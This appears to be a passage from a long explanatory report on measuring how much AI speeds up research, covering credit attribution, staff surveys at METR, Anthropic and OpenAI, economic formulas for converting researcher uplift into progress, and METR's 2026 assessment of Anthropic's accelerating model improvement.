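| How much would be lost without the researcher? | (10 − 1) / 10 | 90% |
| How can the two share the credit so that it adds up to the total? | Average over both orders | 6.5 to the researcher, 3.5 to the AI |

A company deciding whether to keep paying for AI needs the 2.5x or the 60%. If the units measure value, the 2.5x is the uplift in value. A company deciding whether it could do without the researcher needs the 90%. The Shapley split could be useful for dividing a prize, but it does not predict what would happen if the AI or the researcher left. Someone who read the 3.5 as the AI's contribution might expect 6.5 units to remain without the AI, when only 4 would.

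The answers can move in different directions as AI improves. Suppose a better AI produces 5 units alone and 12 with the researcher. The researcher's uplift rises from 2.5x to 3x, but the share of output lost without the researcher falls from 90% to 58%. The researcher's Shapley share falls from 6.5 units to 5.5, even though total output has grown.

The 10 is the easiest number to find because it is what people actually produced. Finding the 4 requires a trial or an estimate of work without AI. Finding the 1 requires knowing what the AI can do alone, so success rates without human intervention are useful. Published figures rarely include all three numbers for the same work.

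### Who had the ideas behind OpenAI's models

For its November report, OpenAI interviewed researchers about who had come up with the main ideas behind two of its models, GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November). The answers differed by team, according to the news site Infobae (2026). Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The researchers who worked on this stage of GPT-6 Astra attributed all the central ideas to people. The company's AI models had helped to implement them.

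For GPT-6.2 Astra, the pre-training researchers described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pre-training, said people had supplied every idea they named for both models.

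For the idea that needed a change from Codex, the credit depends partly on what would have happened without Codex. If the idea and the change were each useless without the other, removing either would lose everything. The researcher and Codex could then each be credited with 100%, while the Shapley rule would give them half each. If the researcher would have found the same change a week later, Codex saved a week, which is a much smaller contribution. An interview about who had the idea does not settle which case applies.

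People may also remember their own part better than the AI's. A researcher who reads an agent's analysis on Monday and has an idea on Thursday may sincerely regard the idea as original. The AI can get too much credit, too. If an agent lists twenty possibilities without indicating which is best, and a researcher picks the right one, the researcher did much of the useful work, even though the transcript would show that the AI suggested it.

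The interviews also concerned ideas that ended up in a released model, so people had already selected and tested them. Several researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that people must check closely before running it at a larger scale. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that a pre-training researcher thought he was better than agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident this would last. The change between the two models, released about two months apart, suggests his doubt may be justified, though the evidence is a few people's accounts of one area of research.

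### Results with no human time to compare

For some recent results, the number 4 in the credit example is unknown because no person has ever produced the result alone. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that another internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years.

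Dividing 80 years by the time the model took would give an enormous uplift that means very little, because nobody worked on Erdős's conjecture full-time for 80 years and nobody knows when people would have settled it. An AI judge that reads a transcript can't tell how long people would have taken either, because it has no human solution to base an estimate on.

A better question is how much sooner the answer came. If mathematicians had a 2% chance of settling the conjecture in any given year, the expected wait would have been 50 years. With a 10% chance, it would have been 10 years. The conjecture's long history slightly favors the lower chance, because a problem with a 10% chance of being solved each year would almost never stay open for 80 years, while one with a 2% chance would do so about a fifth of the time. But the chance might have risen recently as mathematicians developed new methods,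 so this evidence is weak for a single problem.

A list of problems would give a firmer estimate. If mathematicians solved 5 problems a year from a list of 500 before they had AI, and now solve 50 a year with it, the rate has risen tenfold. Someone would have to fix the list before looking at the results, as METR's developers listed their tasks before the coin flip. Otherwise the list would fill up with problems that AI happened to solve, including many that people had never seriously tried.

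For other results, one could estimate how long the work would take people, but nobody would have spent that time. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to translate it into a form that a computer can check. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

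If a specialist could translate one page a day, the whole proof would take 15,000 working days, or about 60 years. If Axiom's staff spent 100 working days directing the agents, the time-savings factor would be 150x. That factor is a poor measure of the result's value, because no one had been willing to pay for 60 years of such work. As with Cadillac tasks, people's choices only place the value within a wide range. The checked proof was probably worth at least the 100 days and the computing costs to Axiom, and less than 15,000 days of a specialist's work to anyone who could have paid for it.

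Even that range is uncertain. Axiom may have valued the publicity as well as the mathematics, which would make the lower limit too high for the proof itself. The upper limit may be too low, because thousands of mathematicians could each benefit a little from a proof that no single funder would have paid for.

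## What researchers report about themselves

When no record shows how long a piece of work would have taken without AI, the people who did it can estimate the time. Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one among its own staff. But respondents have to compare the month they had with one they imagine without AI, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Their answers also depend on what the question leads them to imagine.

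### METR's four questions

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about the value of their work:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
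- What fraction of the value would you have delivered without AI?

The median answers to these three questions were between 1.4x and 2x, compared with 3x for speed. METR had expected the speed answers to be higher because of Cadillac tasks. In its example, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI speeds up nothing else, the week's speed uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even if the website has little value. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger. One possible reason is that some respondents thought about speed when asked about value, which METR believes is common.

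The three value questions did not agree with one another either. METR had intended the answer about the fraction to be roughly the reciprocal of the answer about months, but it found a meaningful discrepancy. Suppose a researcher finishes an analysis in one month with AI and would need two months without it. The researcher could reasonably answer as follows:

| Question | Possible answer | Implied uplift |
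|---|---|---|
| Months without AI | 2 months | 2x |
| Copies without AI | 2 if the work divides neatly, 3 if the copies have to coordinate | 2x to 3x |
| Fraction of the value without AI | 50% if half an analysis is worth half as much, 20% if it is nearly useless | 2x to 5x |

METR expected people to give a higher number of copies than months, for the reason in the table, but the answers did not clearly show this. The form of the answer may also matter, because a respondent can type any number of copies, while a fraction has to lie between 0% and 100%, and a tenfold gain corresponds to an answer of 10%. Different people preferred different versions of the question, but using each person's preferred version gave similar results overall.

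METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The 1.3x is close to what developers in METR's 2025 trial had forecast, a 24% cut in their time, or about 1.32x. The trial measured 0.84x. The two groups did different work, but the comparison suggests that people who look back a year may report what they believed then rather than what happened. METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report then.

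### Checking the answers

METR gave each response points for signs of poor quality. A respondent got three points if one answer implied that AI clearly helped and another that it clearly harmed, and one point if their answers in months and in copies differed at least threefold. Many respondents got points because the shares of their working time added up to 150% or more. METR removed 10 of the 359 responses it received. About a third of responses showed no signs of poor quality. The value measures correlated moderately with each other.

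These checks can catch careless answers but not mistaken beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks AI doubles the value of their work will answer two months, two copies and half the value, and pass every check. The median for speed was also less stable than the others, because it could change with how strictly METR filtered the responses.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for people's tendency to overestimate gains, or overcorrected. Their work might also suit AI less well, or leave them less free to move to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff were more accurate, which would mean most other respondents' answers were too high.

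METR also looked closely at seven people who gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It was confident that the two whose public work it could see had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their accounts of what AI had done did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

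The sample may also have skewed the results. METR recruited participants through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code. Respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains, so a sample with too many enthusiasts would raise the medians. METR's staff and their contacts responded at much higher rates, and the staff's low answers would have lowered the medians. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200, which may have attracted some people who did not care much about the subject.

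### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff in 2025. According to the blog post *Anthropic Employees Use Claude for 60% of Work, Report 50% Productivity Gain* (2026), respondents used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

Whether the 27% changes the 50% gain depends on what respondents meant by productivity. If they meant value, they had already discounted the extra work. If they meant the amount of work, the extra tasks make up about 16% of everything they produced (27% of 60%). Output of 150 units, compared with 100 without AI, would then include about 24 units of extra work. If that work were worth nothing, the gain would fall from 1.5x to about 1.26x. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys tend to think of the time their current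 tasks would have taken by hand, a comparison that measures uplift on new tasks.

The reported gain also depends on whether a company gives the median or the mean of the answers. *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes a comment on an Anthropic system card (the report published with a new model) in which heavy users of the model reported a median gain of 2x but a mean of more than 3x. A few large answers can produce such a gap. If nine people answer 2x and one answers 14x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.2x.

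Anthropic's later polls gave much higher figures. In spring 2026, it polled 130 people on Slack about Mythos Preview and got a figure of about 4x, which Redwood Research later questioned. In the autumn, staff with its strongest internal model reported 12x. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express, which implies about 6x for that model.

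Newspapers changed the wording of the 12x figure. The Indian Express gives it as an average for productivity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff estimated the model let them work "up to" 12 times as fast, a maximum for speed. Infobae also reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the same as a faster company.

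Amdahl's law is a reason to doubt that 12x is an uplift on old tasks. A researcher who used to work 40 hours a week would finish the same work in 3 hours and 20 minutes at 12 times the speed. Every meeting, decision and paragraph that AI does not speed up has to fit into that time, so AI must have sped up at least 92% of the old week. A researcher who runs many agents could more easily be 12 times as fast at a new mix of tasks, including many that nobody would have done by hand.

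### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 assessment

In early 2026 Anthropic surveyed 16 staff to help judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating research, as part of deciding whether the model was dangerous. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic asked the staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. None of them believed the model met that threshold, according to Anthropic's risk report.

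METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found serious problems with this evidence. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would still have been unanimous even if all 16 had thought the chance was 45%.

METR thought the survey's wording could also lead staff to understate what the model could do. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for deciding whether a higher tier of its safety policy applied, and the heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both minor problems compared with the missing low options.

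Five of the 16 initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with people who had given the reassuring answer, so any misunderstanding among them would have remained. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but warned that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

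One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for other reasons, including its own tests and the months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating research. It also objected to asking whether AI could completely replace a researcher, because AI might speed up progress enormously without doing so if it did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

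METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, a description of how long participants had used the model, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or letting participants enter any percentage. It wrote a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct its statement about the missing answer. The Mythos Preview poll was eight times as large as the Opus 4.6 survey, but it measured productivity, so it did not fix the question about replacing a researcher.

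By the autumn, Anthropic was also publishing estimates for the company as a whole. thezvi cites at least 1.5x from the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7x from the Haiku one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that after METR published its investigation in November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

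### What people would give up to keep AI

A survey can ask what people would trade for access to AI instead of asking for a multiplier. For its November report, OpenAI asked staff in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports 101 respondents.

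The headcount question is METR's question about copies in reverse. If a team of 10 would give up at most 4 members to keep its agents, then 6 people with agents are about as useful as 10 without them, and each person with agents is worth 10/6, or 1.67, people without. This is within the 1.4x to 2x range of METR's survey, although OpenAI's researchers use AI much more than most technical workers do.

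The same conversion shows how much other figures would mean if they described a trade of this kind.

| Reported figure | Share of a team it would be worth losing to keep AI |
|---|---|
| METR's respondents, value: 1.4x to 2x | 29% to 50% |
| OpenAI's researchers: 1.67x | 40% (their actual answer) |
| METR's respondents, speed: 3x | 67% |
| Anthropic's staff, spring 2026: 4x | 75% |
| Anthropic's staff, October 2026: 12x | 92% |

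If agents make researchers 12 times as productive, a team of twelve should be willing to do without eleven of its members for three months and keep one person with agents. OpenAI's researchers would not go nearly that far, though OpenAI and Anthropic released their results within two weeks of each other. Anthropic's internal model may be better, but a large part of the difference probably comes from the question researchers were asked. A question about a trade-off makes people consider the whole job, including the parts where a colleague is more useful than an agent. OpenAI's researchers also report large speedups on particular tasks. According to TechRadar, agents have cut the testing of experimental tools from several days to one.

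The 1.67x is still not the uplift in the team's output, because a team that loses 40% of its people usually loses less than 40% of its results. The answer about computing power makes it possible to estimate that uplift. Suppose output depends on people and computing power through a Cobb-Douglas function, the kind Kwa used for code and other work, with exponents that add up to 1. Losing the agents then has to reduce output by as much as losing 40% of the people, and by as much as losing 30% of the computing power. Those two losses are equal only if the exponent is about 0.41 for people and 0.59 for computing power, in which case the agents multiply output by about 1.23. This is only a rough estimate because it combines medians from two separate questions, but it shows that a researcher can value agents at two-thirds of an extra colleague while the team produces only about a quarter more.

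Nobody at OpenAI had to send a colleague home, so people could exaggerate their answers without consequence. Some may have been reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically, which would make the figure too low. Three months is also a short time to adjust, so a team that has reorganised its work around agents would lose more by suddenly giving them up than it gained by adopting them, as with the developers who had lost practice at coding by hand.

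Infobae reports that in another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. The poll does not show how much more they valued the newest model. OpenAI could find out by offering two engineers, then five, until researchers changed their minds.

METR reports that its median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. If pay were proportional to the value of work, this would imply that AI makes their work about 1.41 times as valuable, since 71% of their pay with AI would equal their full pay without it. But employees whose work becomes more valuable usually do not receive most of the gain, so the 29% may partly reflect convenience or fear of falling behind colleagues.

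METR calls this evidence weak. It did not know participants' salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. The answers also varied widely, and some people would have paid more than their whole estimated salary. METR suggests asking employers instead, and asking about other tools for comparison. Someone who would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar or the internet may simply dislike losing things they use every day.

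It also suggests taking away some participants' AI for a month. In a common design from experimental economics, each person names the smallest payment they would accept to give up the tools, and the researchers then draw a price at random. Anyone whose figure is at or below that price receives it and loses access. This gives people a reason to answer truthfully, because naming too high a figure could make them miss a payment they would have accepted, and naming too low a figure could make them give up the tools for less than they are worth to them. Something similar happened by accident in METR's later trial, when developers turned down paid work rather than do half of it without AI.

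### Hours saved and untested hypotheses

A survey can also ask people how many hours AI saves them. This is easier to imagine than a multiplier, but the answer can mean two things. If a scientist with a 40-hour week reports saving seven hours, this week's work could have taken 47 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.18x on new tasks, or the old 40 hours of work could now take 33, an uplift of 1.21x on old tasks. The difference hardly matters at this size. For 30 hours saved, however, the two readings would give 1.75x and 4x, so the question would work badly for the heavy users at AI companies.

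Other surveys ask about particular tasks. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists and analysed messages from 1,819 researchers who had joined its free academic programme. The scientists said they did research tasks nearly twice as fast with ChatGPT. They estimated that coding would take about three times as long without it, and coming up with ideas about twice as long. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. The participants had chosen to join the programme, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

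A large speedup on some tasks may save only a modest amount of time over a whole week. If a scientist does 14 hours' worth of tasks twice as fast in a 40-hour week, they save seven hours, which makes the whole week's work only about 1.2x faster.

A survey could also ask about something scientists can observe without imagining a world without AI, such as whether their backlog of untested hypotheses is growing. The backlog can grow even when AI helps. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test all of them. With AI it thinks of 20 and tests 12, so its backlog grows by 8 a month although it tests 20% more than before. A second laboratory still thinks of 10 a month but can now test 12, so its backlog shrinks until it runs out of old ideas. Until then, AI raises the number of tests by the same amount in both. The direction of the backlog therefore shows whether AI speeds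 up thinking of hypotheses or testing them more, which a scientist's estimate of hours saved does not show.

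## From a faster researcher to faster progress

Even if researchers at Anthropic were 12 times as productive, as they estimated in October 2026, the company's models would not improve 12 times as fast. AI researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, so a team that has ideas faster also needs more computing power to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

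### The labour and compute formula

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research converts faster researchers into faster progress with this approximation:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the factor by which AI speeds up all of the staff's work, and compute is the factor by which their computing power for experiments increases. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both doubles the pace. With compute unchanged, doubling the staff's speed multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46. The researcher uplift of 2.83x that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code multiplies it by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5x.

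The formula covers only better algorithms, which let a company train an equally good model with less computing power. Models also improve because companies train them on more computers. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up:

overall pace = 2/3 × pace of algorithmic progress + 1/3

With this step, Kwa's uplift makes overall progress 1.5x as fast instead of 1.77x, and doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of 5.3x instead of 3.5x. The 1.77x figure applies to overall progress only if AI speeds up every source of progress as much as it speeds up algorithms.

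Greenblatt's formula also doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances. He trusts its shape only while labour and compute grow by less than about 30-fold, and he is unsure of the exponents.

### What a true 4x would imply

Greenblatt applied the formula to the 4x "productivity uplift" that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview. If staff really worked as if they were four times as fast at everything, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. That is close to the doubling that Anthropic calls a "dramatic acceleration". In that case, Greenblatt would have cut his median forecast for the full automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years, mostly because a true 4x uplift would mean AI was already more capable than he had thought.

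He considered a true 4x very unlikely. His low-confidence guess was about 1.55x, which, by the formulas, corresponds to a gain of about 1.2x in overall progress.

The conclusion depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt finds values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The trade-offs that OpenAI's researchers reported between colleagues, computers and agents implied a value of about 0.41.

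| Exponent for labour | Algorithmic progress at 4x labour | Overall progress at 4x labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.41 | 1.8x | 1.5x | 9.3x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

Anthropic estimated that AI would double its overall progress only at an uplift roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40x if it observed 4x. At 40x, Greenblatt's formulas give overall progress 5.4 times as fast. For 40x to only double progress, the exponent for labour would have to be about 0.25, below the range he finds plausible. As he understands it, the AI Futures Project's model needs about 8x for a doubling. He suggested that Anthropic might have meant that its survey, which he thought mostly recorded impressions, would show 40x by the time progress had doubled. If so, the 4x does not measure labour and does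 not belong in the formula.

### Amdahl's law for a whole company

The formula assumes that faster staff can always partly make up for a shortage of computers. People skeptical of large speedups doubt this, and they also doubt that AI can speed up every kind of research work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the law to the multipliers in *AI 2027*, which rise from 5x for an AI that outperforms the best human coders to 25x, 250x and finally 2,000x.

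Under Amdahl's law, a 25x speedup is possible only if the work that AI does not speed up took less than 4% of the original time. For 2,000x, the limit is 0.05%, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. According to the essay, building a model includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and companies keep adding new kinds of work, some of which will probably be hard to automate.

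*AI 2027*'s supporting research had already answered part of this objection. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed this up, but AI becomes much better than people at choosing which experiments to run. Progress could then more than double, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. Amdahl's law does not cover this case, since it assumes that the work stays the same. The essay replies that choosing experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late, and that a company can't compensate for every slow activity in this way.

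A second answer persuaded the essay's author. The forecast's milestones describe an AI that is better than people at nearly every part of the job, including the part that is hardest for AI. A task that is hard to automate therefore delays the milestone but does not slow research afterwards. The author agreed that his point about Amdahl's law had mostly depended on misunderstanding this. The disagreement then moved to how long AI will take to master the hardest tasks.

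Computing power would still limit AI research even if AI could do every task. One commenter on the essay imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, and expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast. The example isolates the effect of labour because pure mathematics, unlike AI research, needs hardly any computers for experiments.

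Defenders of large speedups also argue that if an AI company's researchers worked 100 times more slowly, it would surely fall far behind its rivals, even with the same computers, so researchers who worked 100 times as fast should pull far ahead. Greenblatt's formula has this symmetry, with progress changing by a factor of about 12.6 in either direction. But if labour and compute are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the same weights, the slow company makes progress 55 times more slowly while the fast one gains only 2.2x, because slow researchers leave computers idle and fast ones soon run short of them.

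The elasticity therefore matters much more here than it did in Kwa's estimate from code. Greenblatt thinks it is closer to 1, the value his formula assumes. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate it from changes in the prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. They suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Under Greenblatt's formula, managers should answer about 1.46x, 1.37x and 2x. If they expected little from either alone but a doubling from both, that would suggest that researchers and compute are strong complements.

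### Limits on parallel work

AI agents add to the number of researchers as well as speeding up existing ones. Business Today reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working simultaneously on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Useful research doesn't grow in proportion to the number of agents if many of them test the same idea or wait for the same result.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, argues that standard growth models ignore the limits on doing research in parallel. The models allow for diminishing returns, but still assume that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find an improvement,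 install it and test it, usually several times over.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a similar limit. First, some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. Second, researchers have to divide up the promising ideas, learn from one another's results and combine them. AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share complete logs, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model also have similar biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

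What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly tools for working in parallel improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, progress accelerates as the standard models predict.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, only later.
- If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a continuing acceleration.

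Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, for a fixed time and recording when additional agents mostly duplicate work. The short deadline would separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to become harder to find over months or years.

### When faster progress sustains itself

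AI can speed up a company's progress without starting a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next by a growing amount. Cunningham and colleagues study what they call self-sustaining acceleration, the stronger possibility that progress in capabilities keeps accelerating even if a company adds no staff or computing power.

The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, algorithms that make training 10% more efficient add about 0.6 index points, which also makes the model more useful for research. The loop sustains an acceleration only if those 0.6 points raise the company's research effort by more than 10%, or about 15% per index point. This assumes that algorithmic progress has kept pace with research effort, with both roughly tripling each year.

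Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from two years of models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. If staff had since become four times as productive, the gain would be about 9% per point, though they think a fourfold increase is very likely too high. The effect on research is smaller than the effect on staff because research also needs computers. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, 9% would fall to about 5%.

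An uplift of about 12x over the same 16 points would just reach the threshold if research depended on labour alone. But the staff who reported 12x in October were using a later internal model, which presumably scored higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to grow as models improve, so the two-year average may understate the current gain. As evidence of rapid change, they cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

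In their model, progress could also accelerate only in narrow skills. AI might become very good at tasks that a computer can check, such as making training code run faster, and so keep improving its own training without becoming equally good at work whose results are hard to judge. Most benchmark tasks can be checked by a computer, so a capability index could rise quickly during such an acceleration while the wider economy changed slowly.

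### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anyone who knows how fast a company's models are improving can skip the formulas and compare the present rate with the past one. METR did this in its independent assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic gave them:

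- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- data on training compute and on algorithmic efficiency
- headcount, and records of which staff had contributed which improvements
- surveys of AI uplift by team
- spending on agents, and documents about research that agents had done by themselves
- about 15 interviews with important staff.

METR also met often with two Anthropic researchers it considered the best informed on the subject. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

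The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Accounts of the assessment also give a range of 1.3x to 3x, which is METR's judgement of how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks as of October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR's central estimate is about 2x, and it would not be surprised by either end of the range. The narrower interval is a statistical estimate of how much faster benchmark scores have grown. The wider range is a better measure of the company's actual pace because it allows for faults in the index.

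The unreleased models affect METR's result. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7x Anthropic had reported with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. thezvi notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and then continued at its earlier rate.

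The result also depends on the date at which one splits the data. When Anthropic made similar calculations for Mythos Preview in April, it found growth 1.86 times as fast after Opus 4.5 as before it, but 4.28 times as fast when it split the data at Opus 4.6. The later date left very few models in the recent period, so one strong model strongly influenced the result. METR's data cover a full year, which makes its estimate more stable.

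The choice of index may also change the answer. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch's differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives the top end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents matter more for speeding up AI research. For the same reason, it is probably less representative of progress in general.

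### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it began growing faster. By a rough calculation, if larger training runs supply a third of progress, as Greenblatt estimates, they would have to contribute 3.7 times as much as before to raise the overall pace to 1.9x on their own. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year across the field. If Anthropic's compute had been growing four times a year, that growth would have had to rise to nearly 170 times a year. METR did not need such estimates, because it saw Anthropic's own compute figures.

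This rules out one explanation other than AI, but others remain. METR's statement is about the scaling of compute for training, so extra compute for experiments could also have sped up research. New methods can cause a jump too. Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures by fitting several curves to older data and comparing how well each predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

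METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably accounts for most of the company's current acceleration. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

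Benchmark scores show that the models improved faster, but AI's share of that speedup is harder to establish without a comparable Anthropic that didn't use AI that year. METR had to rely on interviews, surveys and internal analyses, which it found consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret.

### Redactions and disagreement

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the most informative evidence. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state that they depended on redacted material. In its text, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

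Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods, but a less convincing one for withholding aggregate figures, such as how much researchers' time went into each kind of work. Those figures would help outsiders test the 80% without teaching rivals much.

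METR's team had access to the evidence, but much of it allowed several interpretations, and they still disagreed about it at the end. Most of the people on the project concluded that the pace of progress had about doubled. They had reasons to expect less, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on training compute, so a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else. METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in that finding.

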